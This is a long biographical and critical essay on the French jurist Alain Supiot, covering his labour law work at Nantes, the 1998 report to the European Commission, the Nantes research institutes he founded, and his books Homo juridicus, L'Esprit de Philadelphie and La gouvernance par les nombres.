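# Alain Supiot: career and work of a French labour lawyer

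## Legal training and labour law work at Poitiers and Nantes, 1966–2001

Alain Supiot (born in Nantes on 5 June 1949) is a French jurist of labour law and legal theory. He taught at Poitiers and then, for thirty years, at Nantes. From 2012 to 2019 he held a chair at the Collège de France, a Paris institution whose professors lecture to the public and award no degrees, and he is now professor emeritus there. Labour lawyers abroad probably know him best for a 1998 report to the European Commission, which most of them call the Supiot Report. His later books on social justice and on government by numerical targets reached a wider public. Much of that later work goes back to a puzzle about the employment contract that he set out at Nantes in the early 1990s. The employer buys work, but the work cannot be separated from the person who does it.

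Labour law governs relations between employers and workers. Part of it covers individual workers' hours, pay, safety and dismissal. The rest covers collective matters, namely representation, industrial conflict and bargaining. Jeammaud (2005), who co-wrote a textbook with Supiot, stresses this collective side. These collective rules make French labour law more than a system of state protection for employees.

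Labour law covers only paid workers who are subordinate, meaning that they have a legal duty to work under an employer's orders. A self-employed plumber promises a working tap and decides how to do the job, whereas an employed plumber promises to be available from eight until five and to do as the boss says, and gets the protection of labour law in return. The distinction can be hard to draw. Some Breton farmers raise pigs and poultry for large food companies under contracts so restrictive that they live much as employees do. In 1964 the French parliament passed a law to prevent them from being classed as employees, as Supiot recalls in *Para além do emprego*, the Portuguese translation of a preface he wrote in 2016. He had first published on industrial livestock farming and labour law in 1983.

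### Degrees and the road to a chair

A French jurist of Supiot's generation who wanted to become a professor had to earn a doctorat d'État and then pass the agrégation in law. The doctorat d'État, which France abolished in 1984, was a higher doctorate, longer and more substantial than an ordinary PhD. The agrégation is the national competition through which law faculties recruit full professors, and a candidate who passes it can move straight from a junior post to a chair.

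According to his *Curriculum vitæ*, Supiot passed the baccalauréat in philosophy in 1966 and took his law degree in 1970. He then earned a postgraduate diploma in private law in 1971, a sociology degree with a certificate in linguistics in 1972, and a diploma in public law in 1973. In an interview for Le Mensuel de l'Université, *Alain Supiot et l'éthique du Droit* (2007), he said that students in the late 1960s could still follow several courses at once, and that he learned some logic, linguistics and sociology from eminent teachers. These studies confirmed his interest in law, he said, because a lawyer has to combine abstract reasoning with attention to social facts. He thought labour law demanded this more than most other branches, because a labour lawyer must master the logic of contracts and then go beyond it to deal with people's identity and the conflicts of whole groups.

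From 1972 to 1979 he was an assistant in private law at Nantes while he wrote his 1,039-page thesis for the University of Bordeaux I, *Le juge et le droit du travail* ("The judge and labour law"). He defended it on 29 June 1979, a date inferred from his speech *Labour law and debt of life* (2026), which he gave in Bangkok forty-six years later to the day.

These judges sat mostly in the *conseils de prud'hommes*, local labour courts where equal numbers of lay judges from the employers' and workers' sides hear individual disputes. The historian Jean-Claude Farcy lists the thesis under that heading in his *Bibliographie de l'histoire de la justice française (1789-2011)*, and notes that pages 273 to 478, about a fifth of the whole, deal with the trade unions' strategy in the courts. That is a large share for a thesis with "the judge" in its title, but a union that backs one worker's claim may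 be after a ruling it can use against every employer in the trade, so a study of labour judges has to include those who bring them cases.

Supiot summarised the research in the journal *Droit social* in May 1980 and kept writing on the subject for years. The titles in his list of *Publications* (2026) give some idea of his conclusions. He wrote in 1985 on the "decline" of conciliation, the stage at which labour courts first try to settle a case without judgment, and in 1993 on the "impossible reform" of the social courts. In 1987 he published *Les juridictions du travail*, the 768-page volume on labour courts in a multi-volume treatise directed by G. H. Camerlynck. Farcy records that it opens with a chapter of history.

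### Poitiers, Nantes and abroad

Supiot won the agrégation in private law and criminal sciences in 1980 and went to Poitiers as a professor. Two years later he returned to Nantes, where he ran the postgraduate diploma in social law from 1983 to 1995. From 1985 to 2003 he also headed the labour law team of "Droit et changement social" (Law and social change), a research unit attached to the CNRS, France's national research organisation. The CNRS ranked the unit first in its section in 1999 and 2003. In 1990 he founded a research centre for the human sciences in Nantes.

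Supiot regularly spent time abroad. He went to the Institute of Industrial Relations at Berkeley on a Fulbright grant in 1981, and to the European University Institute in Florence on a Jean Monnet fellowship in 1989–90. He spent time in Munich and Bari in 1993 and returned to Florence in 1996. He spent the academic year 1997–98 at the Wissenschaftskolleg in Berlin, an institute for advanced study that hosts invited scholars for a limited stay and leaves them free to pursue their own research.

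After the first Florence year his publications became much more European. In 1992 he produced a two-volume study of cultural diversity and labour law in Europe for the French labour ministry, with Brian Bercusson and the German jurist Ulrich Mückenberger. He and Mückenberger later wrote an essay on French and German labour law as two legal cultures. During the Berlin year he was drafting his best-known work of the period, the report for the European Commission.

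### *Critique du droit du travail* (1994)

Supiot's article "Pourquoi un droit du travail ?" ("Why a labour law?") appeared in *Droit social* in 1990. In 2007 his interviewer at Le Mensuel de l'Université described reading it as a rite of initiation for law students. Supiot answered the question at length in *Critique du droit du travail* (1994, 280 pages), which asks what unites the rules of labour law and argues that labour law exists to manage two contradictions. The same year, he became a co-author of the Dalloz labour law textbook, which sets out those rules in 919 pages.

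The first concerns what the worker sells. Law divides the world into persons and things, and only things can be sold. A labour market therefore has to treat labour as a thing that the worker owns and hires out by the hour. In the 2016 preface, Supiot recounts how lawyers and the early economists and sociologists made this possible by separating work from the person who does it.

But the separation between labour and the worker is a fiction. A landlord can live away from the flat he lets, whereas a worker who hires out eight hours of labour has to be physically present and may get tired, burnt or ill. Whatever the contract names as its object, the employer in practice has a person at his disposal.

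The fiction that labour is a commodity wears people out if nobody corrects it. Supiot said in Bangkok that the trade in labour endangered whole populations in the nineteenth century, and that lawmakers responded first by limiting the hours of women and children. They then introduced social insurance against loss of income through illness, accident, maternity, unemployment or old age. These laws placed a status inside every employment contract, meaning a set of rights that comes with the job and that the two parties cannot bargain away. In Supiot's view, labour law, which employers often describe as a burden on the labour market, is necessary for that market to last, because workers would not survive without its protection.

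The second contradiction Supiot identifies concerns freedom. A contract binds because free and equal parties have agreed to it, but in an employment contract one party agrees to obey the other, so the two are no longer equal once work begins. The law cannot resolve this by declaring the employee free during working hours, because an employee whom nobody may direct is not subordinate, and without subordination there is no employment contract.

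Labour law deals with the problem by giving employees freedom as a group. Although each employee takes orders, together they can form a union, strike, and negotiate with the employer roughly as equals. The collective agreement they obtain sets minimum terms for individual contracts. Labour law also limits the orders themselves. An employer who dismisses someone must have a reason that a judge can examine.

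Supiot contrasts this with two older European views of work. Lawyers in the Roman tradition, strong in France, saw the employment relation as an exchange, a kind of hire. A German tradition saw it as membership of a community, with duties of loyalty and care on both sides. The Roman view leaves out the person, and the German view can leave out the person's freedom. The status inside the contract borrows from both traditions.

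Rules that make obedience bearable also make it respectable, so it is unclear how far Supiot's account vindicates labour law. Gérard Lyon-Caen, one of his co-authors on the Dalloz textbook, called labour law a "reversible technique" in 1995, and the label fits that account well. Supiot came close to agreeing in the 2007 interview, where he complained that law faculties now tolerated his subject mainly as a technique for exploiting the "human resource".

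Another difficulty led to Supiot's next large project. If workers get protection in exchange for subordination, then people who take no orders go without it, and so do people whose contract has just ended.

### *Au-delà de l'emploi* (1999)

In a mission note of 18 July 1996, the European Commission's directorate for social affairs asked for a forward-looking survey of work and labour law across the Community, which then had fifteen member states. Supiot chaired a group of nine lawyers, economists and sociologists from eight countries. The members wrote 45 national reports. In October 1997 they defended an interim version of their joint report in Nantes before unions, employers and officials, and afterwards added a chapter on equality between women and men. Supiot drafted the final text of June 1998. The European Commission (1999) published it, and Flammarion brought it out in Paris as *Au-delà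 de l'emploi*. The English edition is *Beyond Employment* (Supiot, 2001).

Supiot, Casas and colleagues (1998), in *Transformation of labour and future of labour law in Europe*, start from what they call the Fordist model. This was the large industrial firm with mass production, narrow jobs and a hierarchy of managers. Its employees, mostly adult men in full-time permanent posts, accepted a high degree of subordination in return for stability and social insurance for themselves and their families. The group saw this arrangement breaking down. Workers had more skills and needed less direction, competition had grown, and information technology had changed how firms organised production. Married women had entered the labour market in large numbers, and households had become less stable.

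The national reports did not fully support their assumption that unemployment and new management methods would increase the number of self-employed people. The change was more in the kind of self-employment. Some firms used contractors to escape labour law and cut costs, while others used them for their expertise and initiative, so a single legal remedy would suit one case and harm the other.

The group then weighed three strategies. Unions and courts could defend the permanent job without compromise, but labour law might then become a privilege of the few who still had one. They could accept flexibility and guarantee everyone else a minimum, which would also split society in two. The group chose the third strategy, a new "occupational status" (*état professionnel*) that would belong to the person, whatever their job, and last from initial training to retirement.

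That raised the question of what should count. "Employment" was too narrow because it left out bringing up children, training on one's own initiative and voluntary work. The group pointed out that a country can survive a general strike for a while but would last no more than a few days without housework. "Activity", a word then popular in French policy debate, was too broad because it covers all of life. The group settled on "work" and defined it by obligation. The same mountain walk is leisure for a tourist but work for the guide, who is obliged to make it. The obligation need not come from an employer, and a person may take it on freely.

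Social rights would then form four circles, each narrower than the last. Everyone would have the rights in the widest circle, such as health care, whether they work or not. The second circle covers rights that come from unpaid work, such as raising a child. The third covers rights that come with any paid work, including self-employment, such as safety rules. Only the rights in the innermost circle depend on subordination to an employer.

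The group proposed "social drawing rights" to let people move between kinds of work. Supiot had first defined the idea in a 1997 article. A worker would build up a reserve and choose when to draw on it to learn a trade, look after a sick parent, start a business, serve a term in a union or political office, or take a sabbatical. These rights would supplement social security rather than replace it. The group thought parts of the scheme already existed in national law. Some Swedish collective agreements, for instance, required employers to pay into a "security fund" for retraining.

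In a hypothetical case, a woman works in a warehouse for eleven years, until the firm closes it. She trains for a year as an electrician, spends eight months caring for her father after he has a stroke, and then becomes self-employed.

Under rules tied to employment, her seniority and protection against dismissal end with the warehouse contract. Unemployment benefit may cover part of the training, usually on condition that she stays available for work, which she cannot do once her father falls ill. She does not count as working under labour law during those eight months. As a self-employed electrician, she may have to start again in a different insurance scheme.

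Under an occupational status she would keep the same legal standing throughout. The reserve from her warehouse years would pay her an income during the year of training and then the months of care, while her pension and sickness rights continued to build up. Once in business she would lose protection against dismissal, because she would have no employer, but keep the rights that belong to all paid work. She could choose the timing, so she could have begun the training before the warehouse closed. The size of the reserve is a separate question. The group offered a conceptual framework and left the legal forms to each country, so the plan is easy to adapt, but its cost is rather hard to estimate.

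### Responses and replies

The report soon drew attention abroad. In 1999 the American *Comparative Labor Law & Policy Journal* devoted most of an issue to views of the report from outside Europe. *A European perspective on the transformation of work and the future of labour law* (Supiot, Casas and colleagues, 1999) introduced it, and Breen Creighton responded from Australia, Adrián Goldin from Latin America, Takeshi Inagami from Japan, and Anil Verma and Sara Slinn from North America. In France, *Droit social* published a special issue in May 1999, in which the Italian trade union leader Bruno Trentin took up the idea of a new employment contract.

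French critics were harsher. In *Droit social* in 2000, the economist Christophe Ramaux asked whether unstable employment was inevitable. The question was fair, because the group had assumed that the decline of the Fordist job was irreversible, a premise Supiot himself calls a hypothesis. Charley Hannoun went further in 2008, accusing the group of serving global finance by making labour power "liquid".

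Supiot answered that such critics had confused occupational status with flexicurity, the policy of making dismissal easier while supporting people between jobs. He argued that flexicurity starts from what markets require and fits people to it, whereas his group had started from people's needs and capacities. In the interview *Possible Europes*, he added that thinking about labour "beyond employment" does not abolish employment, any more than thinking "beyond France" abolishes France.

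This settles what the group intended. I̶t̶ 

does less to answer Ramaux, whose worry was about effects: if the law makes leaving a job easier to bear, employers may feel freer to end it. Supiot's best defence on this point is that drawing rights serve the worker's own choices, including the choice to leave, and so cover far more than the gap after a dismissal.

He has also said that the Commission hurried to bury the report and turned to other academics for its 2007 policy paper on flexicurity. "Bury" is a little strong, since the Commission had published the text itself and paid for a debate at the London School of Economics on 8 July 2000, which was published as *Labour Law and Social Insurance in the New Economy*. But in 2007 the EU adopted the policy he opposed.

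The group's members had failed to agree on how to renew collective action, so Supiot took up the subject alone in a 2001 article. For the report's second French edition, in 2016, he kept the original text and added a long preface. In it he pointed out that the group had been right to warn that, under a single currency, governments unable to devalue might be able to adjust only through wage cuts.

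In the same preface he saw traces of the report in French law, including unemployment rights that a person can "recharge" by working again and a personal training account that lasts until retirement, but he was wary of them. Such an account can be private savings or a claim on a common fund, and only the second fits his idea of a social drawing right. As evidence he used the older French training system, which relied on a market. According to a Senate report he cites, firms with 10 to 49 employees were paying 50 million euros a year towards training staff in larger firms.

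## Founding the Nantes institutes and turning to legal theory, 1990–2012

In Nantes in 1990, Supiot founded a Maison des sciences de l'homme, a French type of research centre where historians, lawyers, sociologists and others work on joint projects. He directed it until 1995. These dates come from his *Curriculum vitæ*, which covers all his work there. *Genèse d'un projet (1998-2004)*, a history of the sister centre in Strasbourg by that centre, MISHA, gives 1993 as the founding date, perhaps because the Nantes centre acquired its legal status that year.

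The house is named after Ange Guépin, a nineteenth-century Nantes doctor and social reformer. In 1981 Supiot and Philippe Le Pichon had published a critical edition of the survey of Nantes that Guépin wrote with Eugène Bonamy. The editors' introduction discussed how to study a city as a social body, which was also broadly the new centre's purpose.

### The national council, 1998–2000

From 1998 to 2000 Supiot presided over a new national council for the human and social sciences, which had 28 members and could only advise the research minister. The first report, the Conseil national du développement des sciences humaines et sociales' *Premier rapport annuel d'activité* (1999), opens with the Maisons des sciences de l'homme, so Supiot was partly judging his own creation. The council liked the houses because they brought disciplines together every day, which conferences could not do. It also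 saw a risk that one team might take over a house and exclude the rest, or that several teams might put unrelated work under an "umbrella programme" and call it interdisciplinary.

The council, chaired by a lawyer, spent some time on legal form. The Nantes house was a public interest grouping, through which several institutions pooled resources. The council found this form cumbersome and temporary by design, and noted that such a body could hardly hire its own staff. Foundations worked well in Germany and the United States, but French law restricted them heavily.

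French libraries kept only 20 per cent of their holdings on open shelves, and the council wanted the libraries open six days a week from nine in the morning until ten at night. It also argued that counting publications and citations to assess research can identify people who have stopped working, but covers only results and puts disciplines in which researchers write books at a disadvantage. The council said evaluators should behave like judges. They should come from outside the work under review, hear opposing views, serve limited terms and be given time or money for this demanding work.

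The council also described two ways of making French research international. In the "imperial" model, the state projects French scholarship abroad. In the "Hanseatic" model, named after the medieval league of trading cities, researchers join networks on their own initiative. The council wanted public money to support the second. It noted that France had no institute for advanced study like the one in Princeton or the Wissenschaftskolleg in Berlin, where Supiot had just spent a year. It set three conditions for a French one: a scientific council independent of the big Paris institutions, its own money and building, and a director who would stay.

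The research minister told parliament in October 2001 that government policy was in line with the council's findings. His reply to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 56752* mentions research networks, libraries and evaluation, but no institute for advanced study. By then another advisory body had replaced the council.

### An institute for advanced study in Nantes

Supiot built the institute at home in Nantes instead. From 2003 to 2008 he sat on the scientific council of Nantes Métropole, the authority for the city and its suburbs. The mayor, Jean-Marc Ayrault, who later became prime minister, backed the plan, as did the water company Veolia. A trial programme brought scholars to Nantes for short stays from 2005, according to the Institut d'études avancées de Nantes' *History of the site*.

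A decree of 4 April 2008 made the Nantes Institute for Advanced Study a foundation of recognised public interest, a private body that the French state approves and supervises. The institute's *Governance* presents this status as a guarantee of scientific independence. However, the mayor of Nantes chairs the board, and a non-voting government commissioner attends its meetings. The institute was free to choose its scholars but depended on local politicians for much of its money.

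Université de Nantes' *Procès-verbal du Conseil scientifique du 23 juin 2008* (2008) records Supiot's explanation of the project to the university's scientific council. He said that while research agencies were setting programmes, these institutes let researchers set their own. Residents would have light duties, chiefly meeting colleagues at the Maison des sciences de l'homme and giving some public lectures. The project would fund about twenty places at €100,000 each, an expense he compared to that of the large instruments physicists take for granted.

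The institute's other distinctive feature was its focus on the global South. Supiot told the council that about 80 per cent of the people at humanities conferences came from Europe, the United States and Japan, while most of humanity lived elsewhere. He described the notion of social science as a kind of digestive system with which the West absorbs other cultures. If that is right, it does little good to invite African or Indian scholars to supply local examples for a European theory, because they have to be able to question the theory itself. One of the first fellows, the Indian jurist Sitharamam Kakarala, ran a centre in Bangalore that helped young researchers gain some distance from Western science.

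An international, multidisciplinary scientific council chooses the fellows. In ordinary years, 150 to 200 established researchers applied for some fifteen residencies, according to the Institut d'études avancées de Nantes' *Ambition*. Supiot wanted the selection to "provoke the unexpected". One proposal for the first year was to study what people lose when villages disappear. Another scholar did not see land as a Cartesian space at all, and an Italian was studying the tables of figures the European Union had begun using to measure its territories. Supiot thought the three would find something to say to one another, but admitted that the plan might not work.

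The first fellows, who arrived in January 2009, included the American historians Jane Burbank and Frederick Cooper and the Japanese philosopher Osamu Nishitani. That year the institute moved into a new building beside the Loire, on the site of the city's old football stadium. It shares a library and a lecture theatre there with the Maison des sciences de l'homme, which Supiot also founded.

It is hard to measure what an institute like this produces, and Supiot would probably distrust the attempt. Some of the ties lasted, and in 2017 he and Kakarala edited a Euro-Indian book on law and language. In June 2015 a small consortium of institutes that includes Princeton and Berlin invited the Nantes Institute for Advanced Study to join, which the Nantes institute called the highest possible distinction. Similar institutes had opened in Paris, Lyon and Marseille by then.

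Supiot directed the institute until 2013 and chaired its strategic committee until 2020. He also edited a book series with the Paris publisher Fayard, "Poids et mesures du monde" ("Weights and measures of the world"), in which his own *La Gouvernance par les nombres* appeared in 2015.

### Cuts and a new model, 2025–2026

The Institut d'études avancées de Nantes lost about a fifth of its income in one winter. The Pays de la Loire region withdrew its subsidy for 2025, worth €200,000 a year or 10 per cent of the budget. In December 2024 the Swiss state secretariat for research froze its funding of the same amount, which the institute described as a domino effect of the first loss. Nantes Métropole and Veolia remained funders.

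Much of the staff of the Nantes Institute for Advanced Studies left between July and September 2025 under a redundancy plan, which reduced the core team to four. The institute also decided to give up its 2008 legal form, which it called highly protective but heavily restrictive. Supiot's council had described French foundations in similar terms in 1999. The institute is now a foundation under the Nantes Université Foundation.

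The new residency model combines long stays for researchers from around the world with more flexible stays for young researchers and group projects. Much of the work now happens in thematic chairs that the institute runs with local partners. One is about living within planetary limits and involves the city's planning agency, its architecture school and an engineering group. Another is about commons, resources that people share and manage together. The director, Sophie Halart, reports in *2026–2027* that the institute received ten researchers, artists and guests in 2025–26 but could not launch its international call for applications that year.

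The institute still emphasises the global south. Three Mexican researchers took part in the commons chair, and a call for a visual artist to start in September 2026 was open only to artists from the global south. Its method has changed more. In 2008 its main appeal was that scholars set their own programme, but in a chair, the theme and the paying partners determine much of that programme. The institute may need such chairs to survive, and they can still produce unexpected results, but they will make it harder to maintain the kind of place Supiot described to the university.

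### *Homo juridicus* (2005)

When he presented the institute in 2008, Supiot asked whether medicine was still a science of man or had become a branch of veterinary science. The remark is easier to understand in light of *Homo juridicus* (2005), his first book on law in general.

The book starts from the idea that human beings live in two worlds. They have bodies, which get hungry and die, but they also live among words and images, where they can imagine almost anything, including being immortal or all-powerful. Someone who cannot fit the two together goes mad, and nobody can do it alone, because each newcomer needs a place and some limits that other people already recognise. Supiot argues that in the West law has provided much of this, while other civilisations have relied more on ritual or religion. He calls this role the "anthropological function" of law.

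Supiot treats each person as a bearer of shared meaning, and the registration of a birth shows roughly what he means. Before a baby can speak, an official writes down her name, her date of birth and her parents' names. She is now somebody's daughter, belongs to a particular generation, and has rights that she did not earn and cannot sell. She may later quarrel with all this and even change her name, but she will do so in a language and a legal order that existed before her, and in which her "I" already means something to others.

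Supiot got the idea from Pierre Legendre, a psychoanalyst and historian of medieval law. Legendre liked a phrase from Roman law, *vitam instituere*, "to institute life". He held that every society rests on some claim that its members do not prove, such as God, the nation or human dignity, and he called such claims dogmatic without meaning it as an insult. Such a claim acts as a third party in any dealing between two people. Supiot applies this to contracts. Two traders can rely on each other's promises because both recognise something above them that makes promises binding. Without it, the stronger trader decides when the deal is off. On this view, a market needs law before it can exist, so it cannot be the source of law.

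Supiot's case against basing law on biology or economic calculation follows from this. Science can describe how people differ in strength, health or intelligence, but it has not shown that they are equal in worth. A society that takes its law from biology alone therefore has no reason to keep equality, and the Nazis drew that conclusion. Similarly, if a rule is good whenever its benefits exceed its costs, then any right can be given up for a large enough benefit, including the right not to be treated as a thing. Supiot accepts biology and economics as ways of finding things out, but objects when people take commands from them.

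*SUPIOT Alain*, a profile from the University of Liège in Belgium, which gave him an honorary doctorate in 2019, admires the book's erudition but questions one of its premises, that the aspiration to justice is a fundamental anthropological fact. The profile places the book in the natural law tradition, which holds that some principles of justice stand above the laws states make.

The historian of Roman law Yan Thomas had attacked the wider school of thought in the review *Le Débat* in 1998. For Thomas the legal person was a technical device that Roman lawyers used to sort out property and obligations, not to define what a human being is. One man could thus count as several persons, and several men as one.

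Supiot can accept much of this, since he too thinks the legal person is an artifice. He would reply that people come to live inside such artifices. I find it harder to see how the anthropological function could settle a particular dispute, such as who may be registered as a child's parent.

It is a reason to have some rule about parentage, and it leaves open which one.

### *L'Esprit de Philadelphie* (2010)

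From 2004 to 2006 Supiot chaired a research group on social protection for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions set labour standards. He also drafted the outline of an agreement to extend social protection to people without it. His next book, *L'Esprit de Philadelphie*, took its title from the ILO's history. It is an angry book of 182 pages, published in 2010, after the financial crash.

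The ILO's conference adopted the Declaration of Philadelphia on 10 May 1944. The Declaration begins with the principles that labour is not a commodity, that lasting progress needs freedom of expression and association, and that poverty anywhere endangers prosperity everywhere. It then states that all human beings, whatever their race, creed or sex, have the right to pursue their material well-being and spiritual development in freedom, dignity and economic security. Governments are to make this the central aim of their policies, and should accept economic and financial measures only so far as they help to achieve it. The Declaration also lists programmes ranging from full employment and collective bargaining to housing and schools.

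Supiot's main concern is the order of ends and means. He argues that in 1944 social justice was the end and the economy a means to it, but that governments have since reversed this order, so that workers, public services and the law are now judged by what they contribute to competitiveness. He calls the result the Total Market, an order in which states and laws serve market competition. The name recalls the "total mobilisation" of the First World War, when states treated people as material to use up.

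Once capital and goods move freely, a firm can choose the country whose rules cost it least, and countries begin to compete through their laws. The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports encouraged this competition by ranking countries' regulations, and for some years they gave better marks to labour laws that made hiring and dismissal easier.

Supiot's European example is the Viking case of December 2007. A Finnish ferry company wanted to put a ship under the Estonian flag and pay Estonian wages, and the seamen's union threatened to strike. The European Court of Justice recognised a right to strike, but held that such a strike restricts the company's freedom to establish itself in another member state, so the union must show that the strike is justified and proportionate. Under the Declaration, the company's freedom would instead have to be justified by its effects on workers.

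The second half of the book sets out what a return to the principles of the Declaration of Philadelphia would require, under the headings of limits, measure, capacity to act, responsibility and solidarity. "Measure" means judging a policy by its effect on people's lives, since the employment rate can rise while jobs get worse.

The book can make 1944 look better than it was. The Declaration allowed colonial powers to apply its principles gradually to what it called dependent peoples. It also gave the ILO the task of examining the world's economic and financial policies, but no power to stop them. Supiot's argument survives the allowance for colonial powers, because he uses the Declaration as a standard, and a standard can be better than the people who wrote it. The ILO's lack of power is a more awkward problem for him as a lawyer.

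In June 2010 the journal *Social & Legal Studies* gave 36 pages to a debate with Supiot, "Labour, Constitution and a Sense of Measure". Emilios Christodoulidis and Ruth Dukes introduced an English translation of the chapter on measure, and Keith Ewing, Tonia Novitz, Florian Rödl and Charles Woolfson responded. The four respondents were well placed to discuss the gap between a declaration and a court order, because Ewing and Novitz had written on the right to strike, Rödl on labour law in the European constitution, and Woolfson on Baltic workers and Laval, the companion case to Viking. In Laval, Swedish unions had blockaded a building site to make a Latvian contractor sign a Swedish collective agreement. The European court ruled against the unions, and in December 2009 a Swedish court ordered them to pay damages.

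## The Collège de France chair and "Governance by Numbers", 2012–2019

In 2012 Supiot left his post at Nantes for the Collège de France, whose Assembly of Professors elects each new colleague. The lectures are free, and anyone may attend without registering while seats last, according to its *Programme 2014/2015* (2014).

Stergiou (2018), in *L'esprit d'Alain Supiot*, calls Supiot the first professor of social law in the history of the Collège de France. In France, social law covers labour law, social security and public assistance. Professors taught law at the Collège without a break from 1612 to 1919. Teaching resumed seventy years later, with a chair in international law and another in comparative law.

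His chair was called "État social et mondialisation : analyse juridique des solidarités" ("The social state and globalisation: a legal analysis of forms of solidarity"). Supiot (2012) explains these terms in his inaugural lecture, *The Grandeur and Misery of the Social State*. "Social state" is his name for the welfare state, including labour law and public services as well as benefits. "Solidarity" comes from Roman law. He likes the word because it is neutral. It means that something holds a group together, but doesn't specify whether that is family feeling, religion or a pension scheme.

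"Mondialisation" is harder to translate, because English has only "globalisation" for two things that Supiot distinguishes. He draws on the French *monde*, a world fit to live in, as opposed to *immonde*, foul. Mondialisation then means making the planet habitable, which different societies have to do together, while globalisation is the spread of one market order. He adds that people who call globalisation inevitable confuse technological change with political choice. In his view, technology has irreversibly abolished distance and exposed everyone to the same risks, but governments chose to free the movement of capital and goods and could choose otherwise.

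### The inaugural lecture

Supiot gave the lecture on 29 November 2012 and began with Franz Kafka, who spent his career as a lawyer at the Workers' Accident Insurance Institute in Bohemia. Kafka visited factories and dealt with men whom machines had maimed. He was astonished that they came to ask for help instead of storming the building. Supiot drew two lessons from this. The first was that compensation was the price of the human damage industry caused, and those who paid it kept it as low as they could. The second was that without compensation, somebody would sooner or later storm the building.

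The "grandeur" of the title refers to what three countries built from such beginnings. German jurists, above all Hugo Sinzheimer, developed modern labour law. Britain designed universal social security, and France supplied a theory of public service in which serving the public both justified and limited the state's authority. For Supiot, the most distinctive feature of the social state is that it lets citizens change its rules through unions, strikes and bargaining, which dictatorships of every political kind have refused to allow.

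Supiot attributed the "misery" of the social state partly to the competition between national laws that he had described in *L'Esprit de Philadelphie*, but he was harder on the faults it had from the start. He argued that because people pay into and draw from a huge, anonymous system, they stop noticing that they are supporting one another, and come to see benefits as manna and contributions as a racket. The social state had also accepted dehumanising work as necessary for progress, with only money and time off as compensation.

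He left his audience with three questions for the years ahead: whether government by numbers was replacing government by law; whether families, religious groups and mutual societies would relieve the state or undermine it; and what social justice could mean beyond sharing out wealth and recognising people's identities.

### The courses, year by year

Supiot summarised his teaching in the Collège's yearbook under the chair's title, *État social et mondialisation*. In 2012–13 he lectured on the shift from government by laws to governance by numbers, and in 2013–14 on allegiance. His next two courses were on international social justice. In 2014–15 he covered the origins of the idea and how the ILO applied it, and in 2015–16 he turned to the United Nations, its health and cultural agencies, and the European institutions.

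The 2015–16 lectures have some bearing on the complaint that international social standards lack force. In his summary of the lectures, Supiot compares these standards to a sea anchor, which slows a drifting ship without stopping it. His example is the *contrat nouvelle embauche*, a French employment contract that the government had to give up in 2008 because it breached an ILO convention on dismissal.

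He gave medicines as a less happy example. In 1970 India excluded them from patents, which allowed Indian firms to copy drugs lawfully and sell them cheaply at home and in other poor countries. The 1994 world trade agreement on intellectual property made patents the rule, and exceptions had to be justified on public health grounds. South Africa won some leeway in 2001, after an international campaign over AIDS drugs, but patents remained the rule.

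The last two courses on record, in 2016–17 and 2017–18, dealt with economic democracy, the principle that those who hold economic power must take account of the experience of everyone who helps to produce wealth. In his 2016–17 summary, Supiot goes back to Solon, who in 594 BC cancelled the debts of poor Athenians, banned debt slavery and opened the assembly to men who worked for wages. In his account, the economy was part of democracy from the start, and the idea that it belongs to experts is recent. He applies the theme to the firm in his 2017–18 summary.

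### From laws to numbers

Supiot's lectures of 2012–14 became the 520-page book *La gouvernance par les nombres* (2015). According to ULiège, they return to a theme of *Homo juridicus*, the replacement of law by calculation. The book's long argument covers Pythagoras, Chinese legalism and the Soviet planning office, but its steps are fairly clear.

*Governance by Numbers* begins with the ideal of government by laws, under which rulers obey the same rules as everyone else. Around 500 BC the Athenians changed their word for law from *thesmos*, a law that somebody lays down, to *nomos*, a law that citizens give themselves. Roman lawyers made law a technique that could serve a king as well as a republic, and the medieval Church separated it from theology. Throughout, the law stayed outside and above the people it bound, and set limits within which they were free to pursue their own ends.

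Europeans also had an older dream of harmony through calculation, and Supiot follows its entry into law through four uses of numbers:

- To account. Medieval merchants invented double-entry bookkeeping, which was the first modern institution to give figures legal truth. It turned rights and debts into a table that had to balance, and made money the measure of everything in it.
- To administer. States began to count their people, and statisticians found regularities in marriages, suicides and murders. The average then started to look like a norm.
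- To judge. Leibniz, Condorcet, Laplace and others tried to calculate how far a court should believe a witness.
- To legislate. Once calculation can settle what probably happened, people also use it to settle what the rule should be. Life insurance was a shameful bet on someone's death in the seventeenth century, and by the nineteenth it was a prudent father's duty.

Soviet planning took the last use furthest. The plan drew its authority from a calculation but still reached people as an order from above. Governance by numbers replaces orders with targets. A delivery driver under a speed limit can otherwise drive as he likes, but a target of 140 parcels a day makes him hurry without anyone telling him to. Supiot says this kind of governance starts from people's freedom and tries to programme it.

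Supiot finds the same pattern at every level. Companies set targets for employees, and shareholders set them for companies. France rebuilt its public budget around performance measures in 2001. Article 3 of the European budget treaty, in force since January 2013, sets a goal of balance or surplus, expresses it in figures, fixes a timetable, and provides for automatic correction when a country deviates. The same mechanism applies if voters change the government. He calls the article a perfect model of governance by numbers.

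### Clocks, computers and a bank in Lyon

Supiot links this change to the machines people use as models of the world. Industrial society's model was the clock, and its factories treated workers as cogs. Under Frederick Taylor's "scientific" management, engineers did the thinking and workers carried out prescribed movements. The newer model is the computer, and managers now picture the firm as a programmable system whose units receive signals and adjust to them.

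In 1950 Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), extended that picture to the whole of society. Four years later the management writer Peter Drucker proposed management by objectives. The firm agrees a goal with the employee rather than prescribing each movement, and the employee measures the gap between goal and result and closes it. Drucker thought this would let people act as free men. In Supiot's view, it meant that bosses no longer had to apply pressure from outside because employees had internalised it.

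Supiot's claim is about how managers treat people, and it does not depend on how advanced the machines are, since a firm can treat its staff as programmable with only a spreadsheet. The computers in these lectures carry sales figures and execute trades. The book is not a forecast of today's AI systems, which came after the lectures and on which he commented publicly from 2024.

He also sees a fault in the targets themselves. The French *objectif* means both "goal" and the adjective "objective", and in practice the two meanings merge. An indicator is supposed to describe some reality, but once it becomes a target, it replaces that reality. In his 2015–16 course, he gives the example of some economists who measure innovation by counting patents, although some countries grant patents so freely that the count can rise without anyone inventing more. People governed by such figures may learn to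 manipulate them while keeping their own ideas, but others fall ill.

The first course ended with the example of a bank that had used nearly all of these methods. The Caisse d'épargne Rhône-Alpes Sud constantly compared its branches with one another, and its employees with one another. Officially it set no targets. The only aim was to do better than the rest, so employees could not know at the end of a day whether they had done well. Everything started again the next morning, and any employee could follow every salesperson in the bank live on screen.

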